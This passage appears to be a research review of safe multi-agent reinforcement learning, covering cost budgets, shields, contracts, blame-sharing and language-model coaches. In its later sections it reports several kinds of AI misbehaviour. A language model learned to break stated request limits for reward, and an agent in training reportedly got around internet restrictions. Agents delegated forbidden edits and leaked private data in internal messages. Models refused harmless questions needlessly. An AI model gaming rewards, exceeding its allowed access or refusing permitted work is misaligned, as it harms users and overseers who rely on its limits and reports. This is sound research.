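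For any given target, training tries to reduce whichever is larger, the safety violation or the shortfall in reward. The target shifts the score instead of multiplying it, so a large target doesn't magnify the updates as a large λ does.

The agents train with many different targets. When they act, each one searches for the highest target at which its own learned safety estimate predicts no violation. In theory, the team should then adopt the lowest of these targets. In experiments, though, the agents did about as well when each used its own target, with safety rates changing by only about one percentage point.

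In six simulated navigation tasks with three learners, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for a whole episode. If 2% of agents fail, between 2% and 6% of three-agent episodes include a failure. On one task, the safety rate rose from 93.4% with no safety margin to 100% with the widest, but task performance was slightly worse.

The rival methods were much more sensitive to their settings than Def-MARL. In a task where three agents had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals, teams with a small penalty or a low starting multiplier left one agent behind. With higher values, the agents abandoned the goals and concentrated on safety. Def-MARL teams covered all three goals with the same settings as in every other task.

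Zhang and colleagues also flew the trained policies on small Crazyflie drones, with no separate coach. Three drones flew through a corridor from 16 starting arrangements and seven drones from 9, and every flight succeeded. A central planner that used model predictive control failed in all 16 of its flights, but succeeded in 87.5% when the researchers assigned each drone a goal. Drones that planned separately, also with assigned goals, succeeded in 62.5%.

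In another task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close. The Def-MARL drones learned to wait on opposite sides of the obstacles and take turns watching. They stayed safe in all 16 trials and lost sight of the target for about 86 time steps on average, compared with 206 for the central planner. The planner also stayed safe in every trial, so Def-MARL's advantage was in teamwork. These are some of the best physical tests of a team without a coach, but 16 successes out of 16 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 17%.

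Def-MARL's guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy and an exact safety estimate, which it won't do in practice. The method also doesn't account for noise, disturbances such as gusts of wind, or delays in messages between agents.

### Exploring without losing what works

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* uses the same mathematical form to encourage exploration. Its method, EFXplorer, maximises a bonus for reaching new states without letting the team's task reward fall below its previous level. For each action, it trains on the smaller of the estimated improvement in task reward and the amount by which exploration exceeds a target.

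Suppose an action reduces the expected task reward by 2 but exceeds the exploration target by 5. Training uses the smaller number, −2, so it discourages the action, however novel its results. If the action instead improves the task reward by 3 and exceeds the exploration target by 1, the update uses the exploration term. The exploration target rises only after episodes in which the team did better than its recent standard.

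This could help with the problem of agents that stop exploring, but the condition only protects task reward and does not limit harm. Two robots that had learned to collide at the junction would be earning 12 points. Moving to the safe outcome would lower their reward to 10, which would violate the condition. A designer would have to add a safety limit before the method could make the robots safer.

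### Harm during training

Agents that learn from a budget still have to find out what is dangerous, usually by doing it. *Co2PO* tries to shorten this process by having agents predict hazards and warn each other. Each agent estimates the chance that it will incur a significant cost within the next few steps (eight in the main experiments). If the chance is high enough, it posts a message to a shared blackboard, giving a summary of its position, its intended movement and a signal about yielding. Other agents read up to three of the most relevant messages before they act. The threshold for posting adjusts automatically so that agents post about 5% of the time.

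A multiplier still enforces the budget, which was 25 per episode. On four tasks where teams of two to six agents moved a simulated robot under a speed limit, Co2PO's best policies within the budget earned about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. The warnings seem to explain the gain, because without the blackboard Co2PO earned 1,907 on one task and 1,365 on another, almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904 and 1,374. Training the agents to predict hazards mattered even more. Without this training, the reward on the second task fell from 1,468 to 566 and the final cost rose above the budget.

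Co2PO's agents also depend on the blackboard after training. Several of these methods keep extra components running while the agents act, which weakens the claim that budgets leave nothing to maintain.

| Method | Learners in training | What the agents need when they act |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2 or more | Their policies |
| E2C | 2 to 10 | Their policies |
| Du and colleagues' method | 2 in the budget test | Messages between neighbours |
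| Def-MARL | 2 to 16 | A learned safety estimate in each agent |
| Co2PO | 2 to 6 | A shared blackboard and hazard predictions |

The larger problem is that the agents exceeded the cost budget early in training, which *Co2PO* describes as a deliberate choice to let them explore. The paper's summary gives an average peak cost of 231 on the speed tasks, more than nine times the budget, compared with 2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its detailed results give lower peaks for Co2PO, between 126 and 154, but these are still at least five times the budget.

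The violations were also prolonged. In the same results, Co2PO took between 1.6 and 2.8 million steps to meet the budget, in training runs of 3 million, while MAPPO-Lagrangian took 16,000. The paper acknowledges that violations on this scale may be unacceptable in some real systems, and that the method aims to produce safe policies by the end of training rather than to prevent violations during it.

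A team without a coach can stay within its limit almost from the start, at least on tasks that are easy to begin safely. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost never rose above 4 on the speed tasks, probably because an untrained robot moves too slowly to break a speed limit. On two navigation tasks where agents had to avoid hazards, its cost peaked at 116 and 127. None of the five methods tested, with or without a budget in its objective, got its cost down to 25 by the end of training.

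## The case for coaches that use language models

People usually state safety rules in words, but most of the coaches described so far need someone to turn those words into a formula, a cost function or a list of dangerous states. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, could translate the rules itself.

A coach that uses a language model would help most where rules depend on context or change often. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "keep left unless overtaking". Whether a car is breaking this rule depends on what it is doing and what is around it. Rules also differ between countries and can change, and an engineer who writes cost functions by hand would have to revise them each time. A language model might also recognise harms that nobody can define precisely enough for a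 shield.

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) go further and argue that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete. They point out that an instruction to minimise collisions while maximising throughput applies to 2 robots or 20, whereas hand-tuned weights may not. Managers can also read and approve an objective in plain language. However, much of their evidence comes from single robots, and they acknowledge that there are few direct demonstrations with teams. In their main example, EUREKA, the language model GPT-4 wrote rewards that outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks.

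A language model can coach ordinary learners, such as simulated robots, by helping to compute their reward or cost. It can also coach other language models, which can read its advice directly.

### Turning a written rule into a cost

Wang and colleagues' method, SMALL, is for ordinary learners. It starts with a rule as a person might write it, such as to reach a target without collisions and stay out of the circles. A language model then condenses the rule into one sentence, removing unnecessary detail and replacing synonyms with standard terms.

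An encoder, a smaller network based on the language model BERT, then turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To train the encoder, the researchers used sets of three rules, in which rules 1 and 2 meant much the same and rule 3 was unrelated. The encoder learned to reduce

max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

where D is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin. This reaches zero once the unrelated rule is further from rule 1 than the similar rule is, by at least m. Different wordings of the same rule therefore get similar embeddings.

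During training, hand-written software describes each agent's observations in words, for instance that there is a hazard 3 metres to the north. The encoder turns this description into an embedding too. The agent's predicted cost is

ĉ = v × max(0, s)

where s is a score that rises with the similarity between the two embeddings. A second language model reads the rule and the description, and sets v to 1 if it judges that the agent is breaking the rule and 0 if not.

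Suppose an agent comes close to a hazard that it is required to avoid, and the description scores 0.8 for similarity. The cost is 0 if the second model classifies the agent as having stayed outside the hazard, and 0.8 if the agent went in. Because the similarity score measures how well two texts match, a minor collision and a serious one could receive about the same cost if the software describes them in similar words.

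The agents then train to earn reward while keeping the predicted cost low, using a multiplier as the constrained methods do. They never receive the simulator's count of violations.

Wang and colleagues tested SMALL on LaMaSafe, a set of simulated tasks they built, with rules written in English. In the first environment, a grid world, agents collect balls while avoiding the hazards named in the current rule. In the second, robots travel to targets without touching hazards or each other. In the third, five learning cars share a motorway with five other cars, under four rules from the UK's Highway Code.

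SMALL reduced violations in all three environments, though on the motorway the agents earned about 10–15% less reward in some cases. The table gives averages over three runs for two learners controlling ant-shaped robots. Each violation adds 1 to the cost.

| Training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, with no cost | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL added to HAPPO | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL, with random numbers as the rule's embedding | 13.9 | 34.5 |
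| SMALL, without training the encoder on similar rules | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| SMALL, without the software that condenses descriptions | 7.9 | 9.6 |

The random numbers removed the benefit, which is good evidence that the agents were responding to the rule's meaning. The comparison with HAPPO is less informative because its agents received the rule's embedding as an input but no cost, so nothing in their training discouraged violations. The results show that a cost predicted from language is much better than none, but not whether it is as good as one written by hand.

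### Most language-model rewards aim at coordination

SMALL is unusual because it aims at safety. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) have a language model write reward programs for agents that cook together in a simulated kitchen. In each round, the model proposes several programs, and software rejects any that fail basic checks. A new team trains from scratch with each remaining program. The researchers rank the programs only by the task reward their teams earn, then give the language model a summary of the results before it writes the next set.

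Ranking by task reward is a sensible defence against extra rewards that agents could exploit, but it would reject the right penalty at the junction, where colliding earns more task reward than crossing safely. Another system, *MAESTRO* (2025), also aims to improve coordination. It has a language model set the weights of factors such as delay and queue length in the reward for traffic signals.

### Changing the reward during training

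A supervisor who can give instructions in words will probably want to change them, perhaps to emphasise safety more when people are nearby. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the instructions change during training.

The language model reads an instruction and chooses five weights between 0 and 5. In a task where three agents must each cover a different landmark, the weights apply to closeness to a landmark, coverage by the whole team, collision avoidance, spreading out and speed. The weighted sum is a potential, which produces extra rewards as in potential-based shaping.

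The researchers compared three schedules. The first asked the language model for new weights after every episode. The second divided training into phases and kept the weights fixed within each. The third smoothed the changes using

new weight = 0.2 × (language model's weight) + 0.8 × (old weight)

If the language model raises the collision weight from 1 to 5, the smoothed weight rises to 1.8 and then to 2.44.

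The teams learned with QMIX, an algorithm that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

| Task for three learners | No extra reward | New weights every episode | Fixed within phases | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | 74.4% | 15.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Collecting food together | 0.1% | 95.0% | Over 94% | 95.9% |
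| StarCraft battle | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Keddouri and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how well the team does without help. Agents that almost never collected food benefited from any extra reward, even an unstable one. The landmark team could already do its task fairly well, and constant changes to its reward ruined its learning. The battle team had almost nothing left to gain. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only one task of each kind, and the tasks differ in many other ways. They also note that fixed weights chosen by hand would probably have solved the food task.

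It isn't clear why the landmark team collapsed. The extra rewards were only about 5% as large as the task reward. Changing the potential can stop the shaping terms from cancelling, but the weights changed only between episodes, so the terms within each episode should still have cancelled. The replay buffer may be a better explanation. QMIX keeps learning from this store of 5,000 past episodes, which mixed rewards calculated with different weights. But VDN, a simpler algorithm trained with the same kind of buffer, fell only from 80.0% to 75.2%, well within the variation between runs.

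These figures measure task success, but two smaller tests are more relevant to safety. When the researchers gave ten different instructions to a team that had finished training, its collision rate stayed at 22% because its policy didn't take the instruction as an input. They then told the team to avoid collisions and trained it for another 5,000 episodes, and its success rate fell from 80.0% to 0.5%. Instructions to hurry or to coordinate were just as damaging, so the late change, rather than caution, seems to have caused the drop.

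Even with stable weights, this coach could not make the junction safe, because it works through a potential.

### When the learners are language models

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to answer questions safely with help from another. Some users disguise harmful requests, for instance as role-play, and the model may answer them. It may also refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How can I steal someone's heart?" A common solution is a safeguard, a separate model that replaces any answer it classifies as unsafe with a refusal. It blocks unsafe answers as a shield blocks unsafe actions, but it can't make a needless refusal more helpful.

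In Zhang and colleagues' method, WaltzRL, a conversation agent writes an answer and a feedback agent reviews it. The feedback agent reasons privately, then labels the answer as unsafe, needlessly refusing, both or neither. If it finds a problem, it sends advice to the conversation agent, which writes a new answer. The experiments allowed one round of advice.

A third language model acts as judge during training. An answer scores 1 if the judge finds it neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward is

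a × (improvement × correct) + b × correct + c × valid

Here "improvement" is the new answer's score minus the first answer's, "correct" is 1 if the feedback agent's labels match the judge's and 0 otherwise, and "valid" is 1 if its output has the required format. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each part counts. The feedback agent gets *a* points for improvement when its advice turns an unsafe answer into a good one, but only if it identified the problem correctly.

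The feedback agent first trains alone, then both agents train together. In this second stage, b is set to zero because good answers become so common that the feedback agent might otherwise learn to approve everything.

Setting b to zero also leaves the second stage with no direct penalty for needless interference. If the first answer is good, correctly approving it earns nothing for improvement. If the feedback agent wrongly objects and its advice ruins the answer, the improvement is −1, but the wrong label multiplies it by zero, so both outcomes earn the same reward. This may partly explain why advice rose from 29.9% to 43.1% of answers on harmless but sensitive questions, although it became slightly less common on disguised harmful requests.

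Zhang and colleagues started both agents from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. The table averages three sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones.

| System | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safeguard | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without a coach | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| The same, with a safeguard | 5.3% | 14.9% |
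| Two untrained agents | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Original model with fixed advice based on correct labels | 7.0% | 16.6% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The largest gains were on the hardest sets. Unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on one, and needless refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on another. But ordinary reinforcement learning without a coach produced most of the reduction in refusals. The coach mainly helped with unsafe answers, which fell from 12.2% to 3.7%.

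The feedback agent's explanations also seem to matter. Fixed advice based on perfectly accurate labels led to more needless refusals than advice from an untrained feedback agent that explained its own, less reliable judgement. A model may be less likely to answer a question that looks dangerous without an explanation of why it is harmless.

WaltzRL trains a conversation agent and a feedback agent, and both remain in use after training. An attacker therefore has to fool both, but the feedback agent has to read every answer. It asked for changes to only 6.7% of answers to general questions, and the conversation agent's general abilities barely changed. Only the conversation agent does the task, so these results don't show how well a language model would coach a team.

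### Violations that a coach would have to prevent

An agent that uses software tools can break a rule many steps before it gives an answer. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a single language model on tasks where breaking a rule was possible and earned more reward than any permitted approach. In one task, the agent had to complete computing jobs, and its instructions limited the number of requests it could make to an outside service. Requests over the limit still worked and let the agent do more real work, which the reward measured.

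The table compares the model before training, after training on task reward alone, and after training with a one-point penalty for breaking a rule at any time. Each percentage comes from 48 attempts.

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Jobs completed with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Amount of work done, out of 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

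The model broke the rule more often after training, even though its instructions stated the rule every time. Stating a safety rule is therefore not enough if the reward favours breaking it. A developer might also miss the problem, because the model's task performance was improving. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the model committed a profitable violation in 97.9% of its attempts at those tasks after 128 updates.

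As at the junction, the penalty has to exceed the extra reward from a violation. Adding the penalty after the model had learned to break the rules only partly undid the damage, which is a reason for a coach to act early. Such behaviour can reach beyond simulators. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions.

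Software determined Shen's penalty by checking the record of each attempt against an exact rule, without a language model's judgement. The results therefore show what accurate feedback can achieve, but a coach that relies on a language model will make mistakes.

### When the coach is wrong

After training, the WaltzRL feedback agent's labels matched the judge's on 70.1% of answers to disguised harmful requests and 60.6% of answers to sensitive but harmless ones. The judge was also a language model, so even perfect agreement wouldn't guarantee correct labels.

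The effect of mistakes depends on whether they are random. Suppose a language model at the junction deducts w points whenever it reports a collision, and it notices 70% of collisions but also reports a collision in 30% of safe crossings. When B crosses, A loses an average of 0.7w by crossing and 0.3w by waiting. Waiting is better only if the difference, 0.4w, is more than 2, so the penalty must exceed 5 instead of 2. In general,

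w > 2 / (share of collisions noticed − share of safe crossings wrongly reported)

A larger penalty can therefore make up for random mistakes, but not for a type of collision that the language model always misses. If the model never detects collisions at night, for example, no penalty will discourage them, and robots trained to maximise reward may learn to cross carelessly after dark.

Vague instructions create a similar problem. Su and colleagues point out that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping, and that different language models might turn it into quite different rewards. They also warn that a language model can write a plausible reward that encourages dangerous behaviour. They suggest having a second model or a person check rewards, restricting rewards to safe templates, and testing them in simulation. Shen objects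 to relying on a language model's verdict alone, because it may not show which action broke which rule. A record of the actions is easier for a reviewer to inspect and correct than a verdict.

### Cost and guarantees

Su and colleagues estimate that one call to GPT-4 costs between 1 and 10 cents and takes 1 to 10 seconds. Keddouri and colleagues' much smaller model answered in about 0.2 seconds. Their landmark task ran for 100,000 episodes of 25 steps. At 0.2 seconds per call, calling the model after every episode would add about 5.6 hours if training had to wait for each answer, and calling it at every step would add nearly six days. At 1 cent per call, the calls would cost $1,000 if made after every episode and $25,000 if made at every step. A language model that writes a reward once, before training, avoids almost all of this time and expense, but it can't respond to what the agents do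 during training.

There is also no proof that a language model will recognise every dangerous situation. Wang and colleagues say that SMALL offers no formal guarantee, and its agents still broke rules after training. The researchers suggest combining it with a shield or barrier function, which could prevent the accidents engineers know how to describe. Preventing vaguer harms would still depend on the language model's judgement.

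### Rules that weaken as agents delegate

Another difficulty with teams of language models is that rules can lose their force as the models pass work to each other in words. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this "constraint drift" in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. A summary might turn a rule against deleting files outside one folder into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. An agent allowed only to inspect files might delegate the job to another agent that edits them. Private information can also leak through messages between agents, records can fail to show who authorised an action, and training can reward agents for weakening a rule.

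Li and colleagues object to enforcing essential rules with penalties, because a good enough result can outweigh a penalty. They would reward an agent for useful work only if it had followed the rules throughout.

A study of 4,979 recorded runs of language-model teams handling private information shows the danger of checking only final answers. Without any defence, 27.2% of runs leaked private information in the final answer and 68.8% leaked it in messages between agents. Filtering final answers reduced leaks there to 2.9% but did not change the rate of leaks in messages. Filtering messages and shared memory as well reduced leaks inside the team to 4.6%. A coach like WaltzRL's, which reads only answers, would miss these internal leaks.

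The test applied filters to old records, so it doesn't show how agents would react to having information removed. It also didn't test delegation, so that part of the argument lacks direct evidence. Filters can be too strict. One version removed all the information the agents were allowed to share in their answers.

Li and colleagues propose keeping the current rules in a signed record outside the agents' conversation and checking every critical action against it before allowing the action. This is much like a shield for language models, and like a shield, it needs rules that software can check. They accept that software may not be able to check an instruction such as "be careful with this data", and would leave some such cases to human review.

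## One coach for the team or one for each agent

A team can share one central coach or give every agent its own local coach. A central coach receives all the proposed actions, so at the junction it can let robot A cross whenever robot B waits. But it may have to consider every joint action, and it needs a reliable link to every agent. A local coach considers only its own agent's actions and keeps working when the link fails, but it has to guard against whatever the other agents might do.

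### How quickly joint actions multiply

If each of n agents has k possible actions, a single coach for the team has kⁿ joint actions to consider, while the local coaches have only k × n individual actions in total.

| Agents, with 5 actions each | Joint actions | Individual actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 25 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |

A computer that checked one joint action per microsecond would need almost ten seconds to check the whole list for ten agents, but a robot may need a new command ten times a second. Building the shield in advance doesn't avoid the problem, because the software then has to consider the list for every state in its model.

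A central coach doesn't always need such a list. Gadipudi and colleagues built a barrier filter that needs only one constraint for each pair of agents, so it was still fast enough with 20 agents. The exponential growth mainly affects shields that work through discrete actions.

Coaches can also work with small groups, since safety often depends only on agents that are close together. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, each factored shield covered a block of three by three cells. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes another design, in which an agent's shield merges with those of nearby agents. If every group has at most four agents with five actions each, a shield has to check at most 625 joint actions, however large the team is. That limit no longer holds if ten robots crowd around one exit and form a group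 of ten.

### What a cautious local coach gives up

Suppose A's local coach must keep A safe whatever B does. Crossing is unsafe if B also crosses, so the coach forbids A from crossing. B's coach forbids B from crossing for the same reason. Both robots wait forever, and the team earns 0 instead of 10.

A priority order solves this without communication. *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* (Melcer, 2025) compares it to drivers at a stop sign, who all know who goes first. Each agent's shield works out the same order, then goes through the agents from highest to lowest priority and permits each one as many actions as possible, provided that the agents below it still have a safe action. If A ranks first at the junction, A may cross or wait and B may only wait, so the team can earn 10. Learners with these shields had no violations in several grid worlds, even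 during training.

The calculation needs a model of the environment, and every agent must know everything relevant to safety. If each robot sees only part of the junction, A has to consider what B might believe, what B thinks A believes, and so on. Melcer describes a way to avoid this. Before training, software writes the safety requirements as one logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The formula requires that the agent have at least one permitted action for every observation and that the permitted actions never combine into an unsafe joint action.

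The solver may find no answer, or one that is too restrictive. Letting agents use their recent observations can help, but computation time can grow exponentially with the length of that history. No method can build a shield for every partially observed environment.

### Letting agents rely on each other's promises

A priority order can favour the robot that earns the team less. Suppose the team earns 10 when A crosses alone but only 4 when B does. If B ranks first, A may never cross, and the team then earns at most 4.

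In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli use rewards to choose between safe arrangements. Each agent accepts a local obligation, such as "B always waits", and together these obligations form a contract that must imply the team's safety rule. If B always waits, the robots can't collide, so A's shield can let A cross.

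The software certifies the whole contract at once. It starts with W₀, the set of all states in which no agent has broken its obligation, and repeatedly discards dead ends, as in building an ordinary shield:

Wₖ₊₁ = {x in Wₖ : there are non-empty action lists R¹, …, Rⁿ such that every joint action in R¹ × … × Rⁿ leads only to states in Wₖ}

Each agent has its own list of allowed actions, and every combination of choices from the lists must be safe. If the starting state is not eliminated, the software certifies the contract and gives each agent its list as an action mask. The agents can then act without communicating, as long as each can work out its current mask from its own observations.

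A and B can rely on each other's promises without circular reasoning, because the team starts in a certified state and every permitted joint action leads to another certified state, so no agent is the first to break a promise. An earlier paper, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, put the agents in order and let each rely only on promises from those before it.

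Contracts rule out some safe outcomes that a central shield permits. If the masks let both robots choose freely between crossing and waiting, they also permit a collision. Every safe pair of masks therefore excludes at least one of the three safe outcomes, and the contract determines which.

A bandit algorithm, which divides trials among options with unknown payoffs, chooses between certified contracts. The team trains under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records the average reward. Once it has tried every contract, it chooses the one with the highest value of

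average reward + β√(log(1 + N)/n)

where n is the number of blocks spent on that contract and N is the total for all contracts. Older blocks count for less, because the agents' skills change as they learn. The second term favours contracts that the team has rarely tried lately, and β sets its strength. Trying a contract never puts safety at risk, since every option is certified and the team switches only between episodes. However, nothing guarantees that the algorithm will settle on the best contract.

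The experiments covered 15 algorithmic variants in six simulated environments, with two or three learners and three runs per setting. In one task, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs to a goal. The safety rule requires the runner to have a way back until it reaches the goal. A cautious local shield has to assume that the other agents might step off their plates, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. Under the contract, the other agents must stay on their plates, so the runner can go through.

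In three environments, including this one, no ordinary set of local shields could enforce the full safety rule. In the others, Adalat and colleagues report that agents using contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary local shields, and approached the reward of a centrally controlled team with a central shield. The agents were trained with the shields on, so these results don't show how they would behave without shields.

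Contracts also move much of the central work to an earlier stage. For a line of cars, the software certified 22 of 12,001 candidate contracts. In the pressure-plate task it certified one of two, so the bandit had only one option. If each agent had 20 possible promises, two agents would have 400 possible contracts and ten agents would have about ten trillion. The researchers limit the search, which may exclude the best contract. They report little extra training time, but that excludes the time spent building the library of contracts.

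### Learning safe actions without a model

*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) removes the need for a model or a written safety rule. The agents receive a signal whenever a violation happens, and neural networks use these signals to learn which actions to permit.

Agent i's network gives each of its actions a score, Fᵢ, between 0 and 1, and its shield permits actions that score above 0.5. During training, the system combines these scores into a prediction for the joint action a in state s:

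F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), min(F₁(s, a₁), …, Fₙ(s, aₙ)))

The networks learn to make F close to 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for violations. F can't be lower than the smallest individual score, so it can only be close to 0 for a collision if at least one agent has a low score. That agent's shield then blocks its part of the collision.

D is another learned function, which accounts for safe combinations that the shields block. Suppose the system learns to let A cross but not B. If B crosses alone, the smallest individual score is low even though the outcome is safe. D can supply the correct prediction without changing B's shield. The system therefore learns which agent has the right of way, and nobody has to choose it in advance.

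The proof of safety applies only if F has learned to identify every violation correctly, and F needs violations to learn from. Melcer describes prevention without a model as "best-effort". In tests with two learners, collisions fell to zero during training in a grid world and two simulated kitchens. The grid-world agents at first learned to crash immediately, because a crash ended the episode and avoided the small deduction for each step. The shield soon blocked this shortcut. In the kitchens, agents with an extra collision penalty failed to learn a useful policy, while shielded agents earned nearly as much reward as unshielded agents.

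A shield that changes during training can also destabilise the learners. Melcer and colleagues saw policies that made one action about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next most likely one. If the shield then blocked that action, the following update could be large enough to cause numerical errors. They prevented this by limiting how strongly a policy could favour one action.

The method can't handle deadlocks, which here means states with no safe action. So that an agent can always act, the system divides each agent's scores by its highest score, which means its best action always scores 1. A cart that is already too close to a wall to stop will crash whatever it does, but the shield still has to permit an action. The mistake was moving too fast earlier, but the training signal marks only the crash. Melcer and colleagues suggest also treating any action that leads to a deadlock as unsafe, but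 leave this to future work. Their method also requires every agent to see the full state.

### When three robots meet

Local coaches often check each pair of robots separately, and this can fail even with an exact model. A robot may be able to avoid either of two neighbours but not both, because turning away from one takes it towards the other. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, call such a state a "leaky corner". In their example, three air taxis start at positions that are safe for every pair but still come too close, even though all three try to avoid each other. Air taxis in forward flight are especially vulnerable because they can't stop.

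Calculating the safe states for every possible group would take too long, so the method has three layers. The top layer is the learned policy, which is meant to keep a robot from meeting several neighbours at once. The middle layer finds the neighbour that poses the most urgent danger. The bottom layer is a barrier filter for only the robot and that neighbour. Each of the two robots can solve the same problem and carry out its own half of the answer.

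The policy learns from a penalty that applies only when at least two neighbours are within a certain distance, r. For each neighbour inside that distance, it is

max(0, r − d) × max(0, d × v)

where d is the distance to the neighbour and v is the speed at which the gap is closing. For small drones, r was 1 metre. Suppose two neighbours are 0.8 and 0.6 metres away, and both gaps are closing at 0.5 metres per second. The penalties are 0.08 and 0.12, or 0.20 in total. If either neighbour were absent, the penalty would be zero, because the filter can handle a single pair.

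Choi and colleagues trained four learners at a time. They left the filter off for the first half of training, then gradually increased the safety distance, so this training should be done in a simulator. The filter stayed on in the tests. With eight simulated drones, every drone reached its goal and none came too close to another. With two rival methods, drones were too close in about 9% of the recorded data. On three real drones, the policy finished a course in 13 seconds, while a policy trained without the filter took 25.

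The harder test used simulated air taxis around San Francisco Bay. The table gives averages over 25 episodes. "Too close" means within 1,500 feet.

| Training | 8 taxis merging: travel time | Too close | 16 taxis crossing: travel time | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| With filter | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| With filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

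The penalty clearly helped when routes merged. At the crossing, it shortened journeys by a third compared with no safety training, but the taxis came too close to each other about as often. The formal guarantee covers only pairs of taxis, and these small failure rates show that this limit matters in practice.

### Who should pay for a joint violation

A coach may need to correct one agent and penalise another. Suppose agent A enters a junction out of turn and can no longer brake in time. The coach has to stop agent B, because only B can still prevent the crash. But if the coach penalises B instead of A, A has no incentive to wait its turn.

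Many methods with a shared cost limit split the penalty equally. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) proposes learning the split instead. If N agents share a multiplier λ, agent i pays

Nλρᵢ

for each unit of shared cost, where ρᵢ is its share of responsibility and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose λ is 2.4 at the junction. With equal shares, each robot's penalty for a collision is 2.4, which doesn't determine which one should wait. If A's share is a quarter and B's is three quarters, the penalty is 1.2 for A and 3.6 for B. When both cross, A gets 10.8 and B gets 8.4, compared with 10 for waiting while the other crosses. A therefore always prefers to cross, so B prefers to wait.

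This is a way to improve coordination rather than to find out who was at fault. A careful robot might get the larger share only because it loses less by waiting.

*SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides the cost among the agents according to their influence. It expresses the safety rule in signal temporal logic, which can measure how far a sequence of movements is from breaking the rule. It then calculates how sensitive this margin is to each agent's behaviour. An agent that could have widened the margin with a small change receives a larger share than one that could have done little. The calculation requires a differentiable model of the motion. Two identical robots that approach the junction in the same way would presumably receive equal shares, so they would still need something to break the tie.

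*Who is Responsible?* (2024) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, to explain accidents after they happen. One way to apply it is to start with every agent behaving safely, then switch them one at a time to what they actually did. Each agent's share is the harm added by its switch, averaged over every possible order. If robots A and B collide, whichever switches second adds all the harm, so each is assigned half of it. A third robot parked nearby is assigned none, whereas an equal split would assign it a third. The shares add up to the actual harm. An exact calculation for 20 agents may have to consider over a million groups, so the paper proposes shortcuts for larger teams. It applies its method to three kinds of road-safety violation.

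These measures assign no blame for excessive caution. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) instead measures how much better the team could have performed, and how much of that improvement was possible if only one agent had changed its policy. If both robots wait at the junction, the team loses 10, and either robot could have prevented the whole loss by crossing. Adding the two amounts gives 20, which counts the loss twice, as also happens with collisions. Still, a coach that measures both safety losses and lost performance is less likely to teach a team to stand still.

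### Evidence that could settle the choice

The contract study comes closest to a direct comparison, but its teams had at most three learners. Three agents with five actions each have only 125 joint actions, which a central coach can easily handle. Local coaches kept much of the reward in these small teams, but the study did not test whether they remain practical in teams too large for a central coach.

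A better test would compare central, priority-based and contract shields on the same tasks and safety rule, with teams of 2, 5, 10 and 20 agents. It would measure computing time both before and during training. If the time needed to find a good contract grew as fast as the time needed to build a central shield, contracts would reduce communication but not computation.

The test should also delay and drop messages. Melcer recommends local shields as a backup for teams that normally communicate, but the backup has to work when only some agents lose contact. Suppose A loses its link and falls back on a rule that lets it cross, while the central coach, which has no information about this, sends B across. A and B could then collide, even though each coach is safe when used alone.

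To compare ways of assigning blame, researchers could train identical teams with equal, learned and influence-based penalties, then measure each team's violations and rewards. They could also stage accidents with a known cause, such as one robot ignoring its turn, and check whether each method penalises that robot. A method that always penalises the robot at fault might still train a worse team than one that penalises whichever robot can most easily wait.

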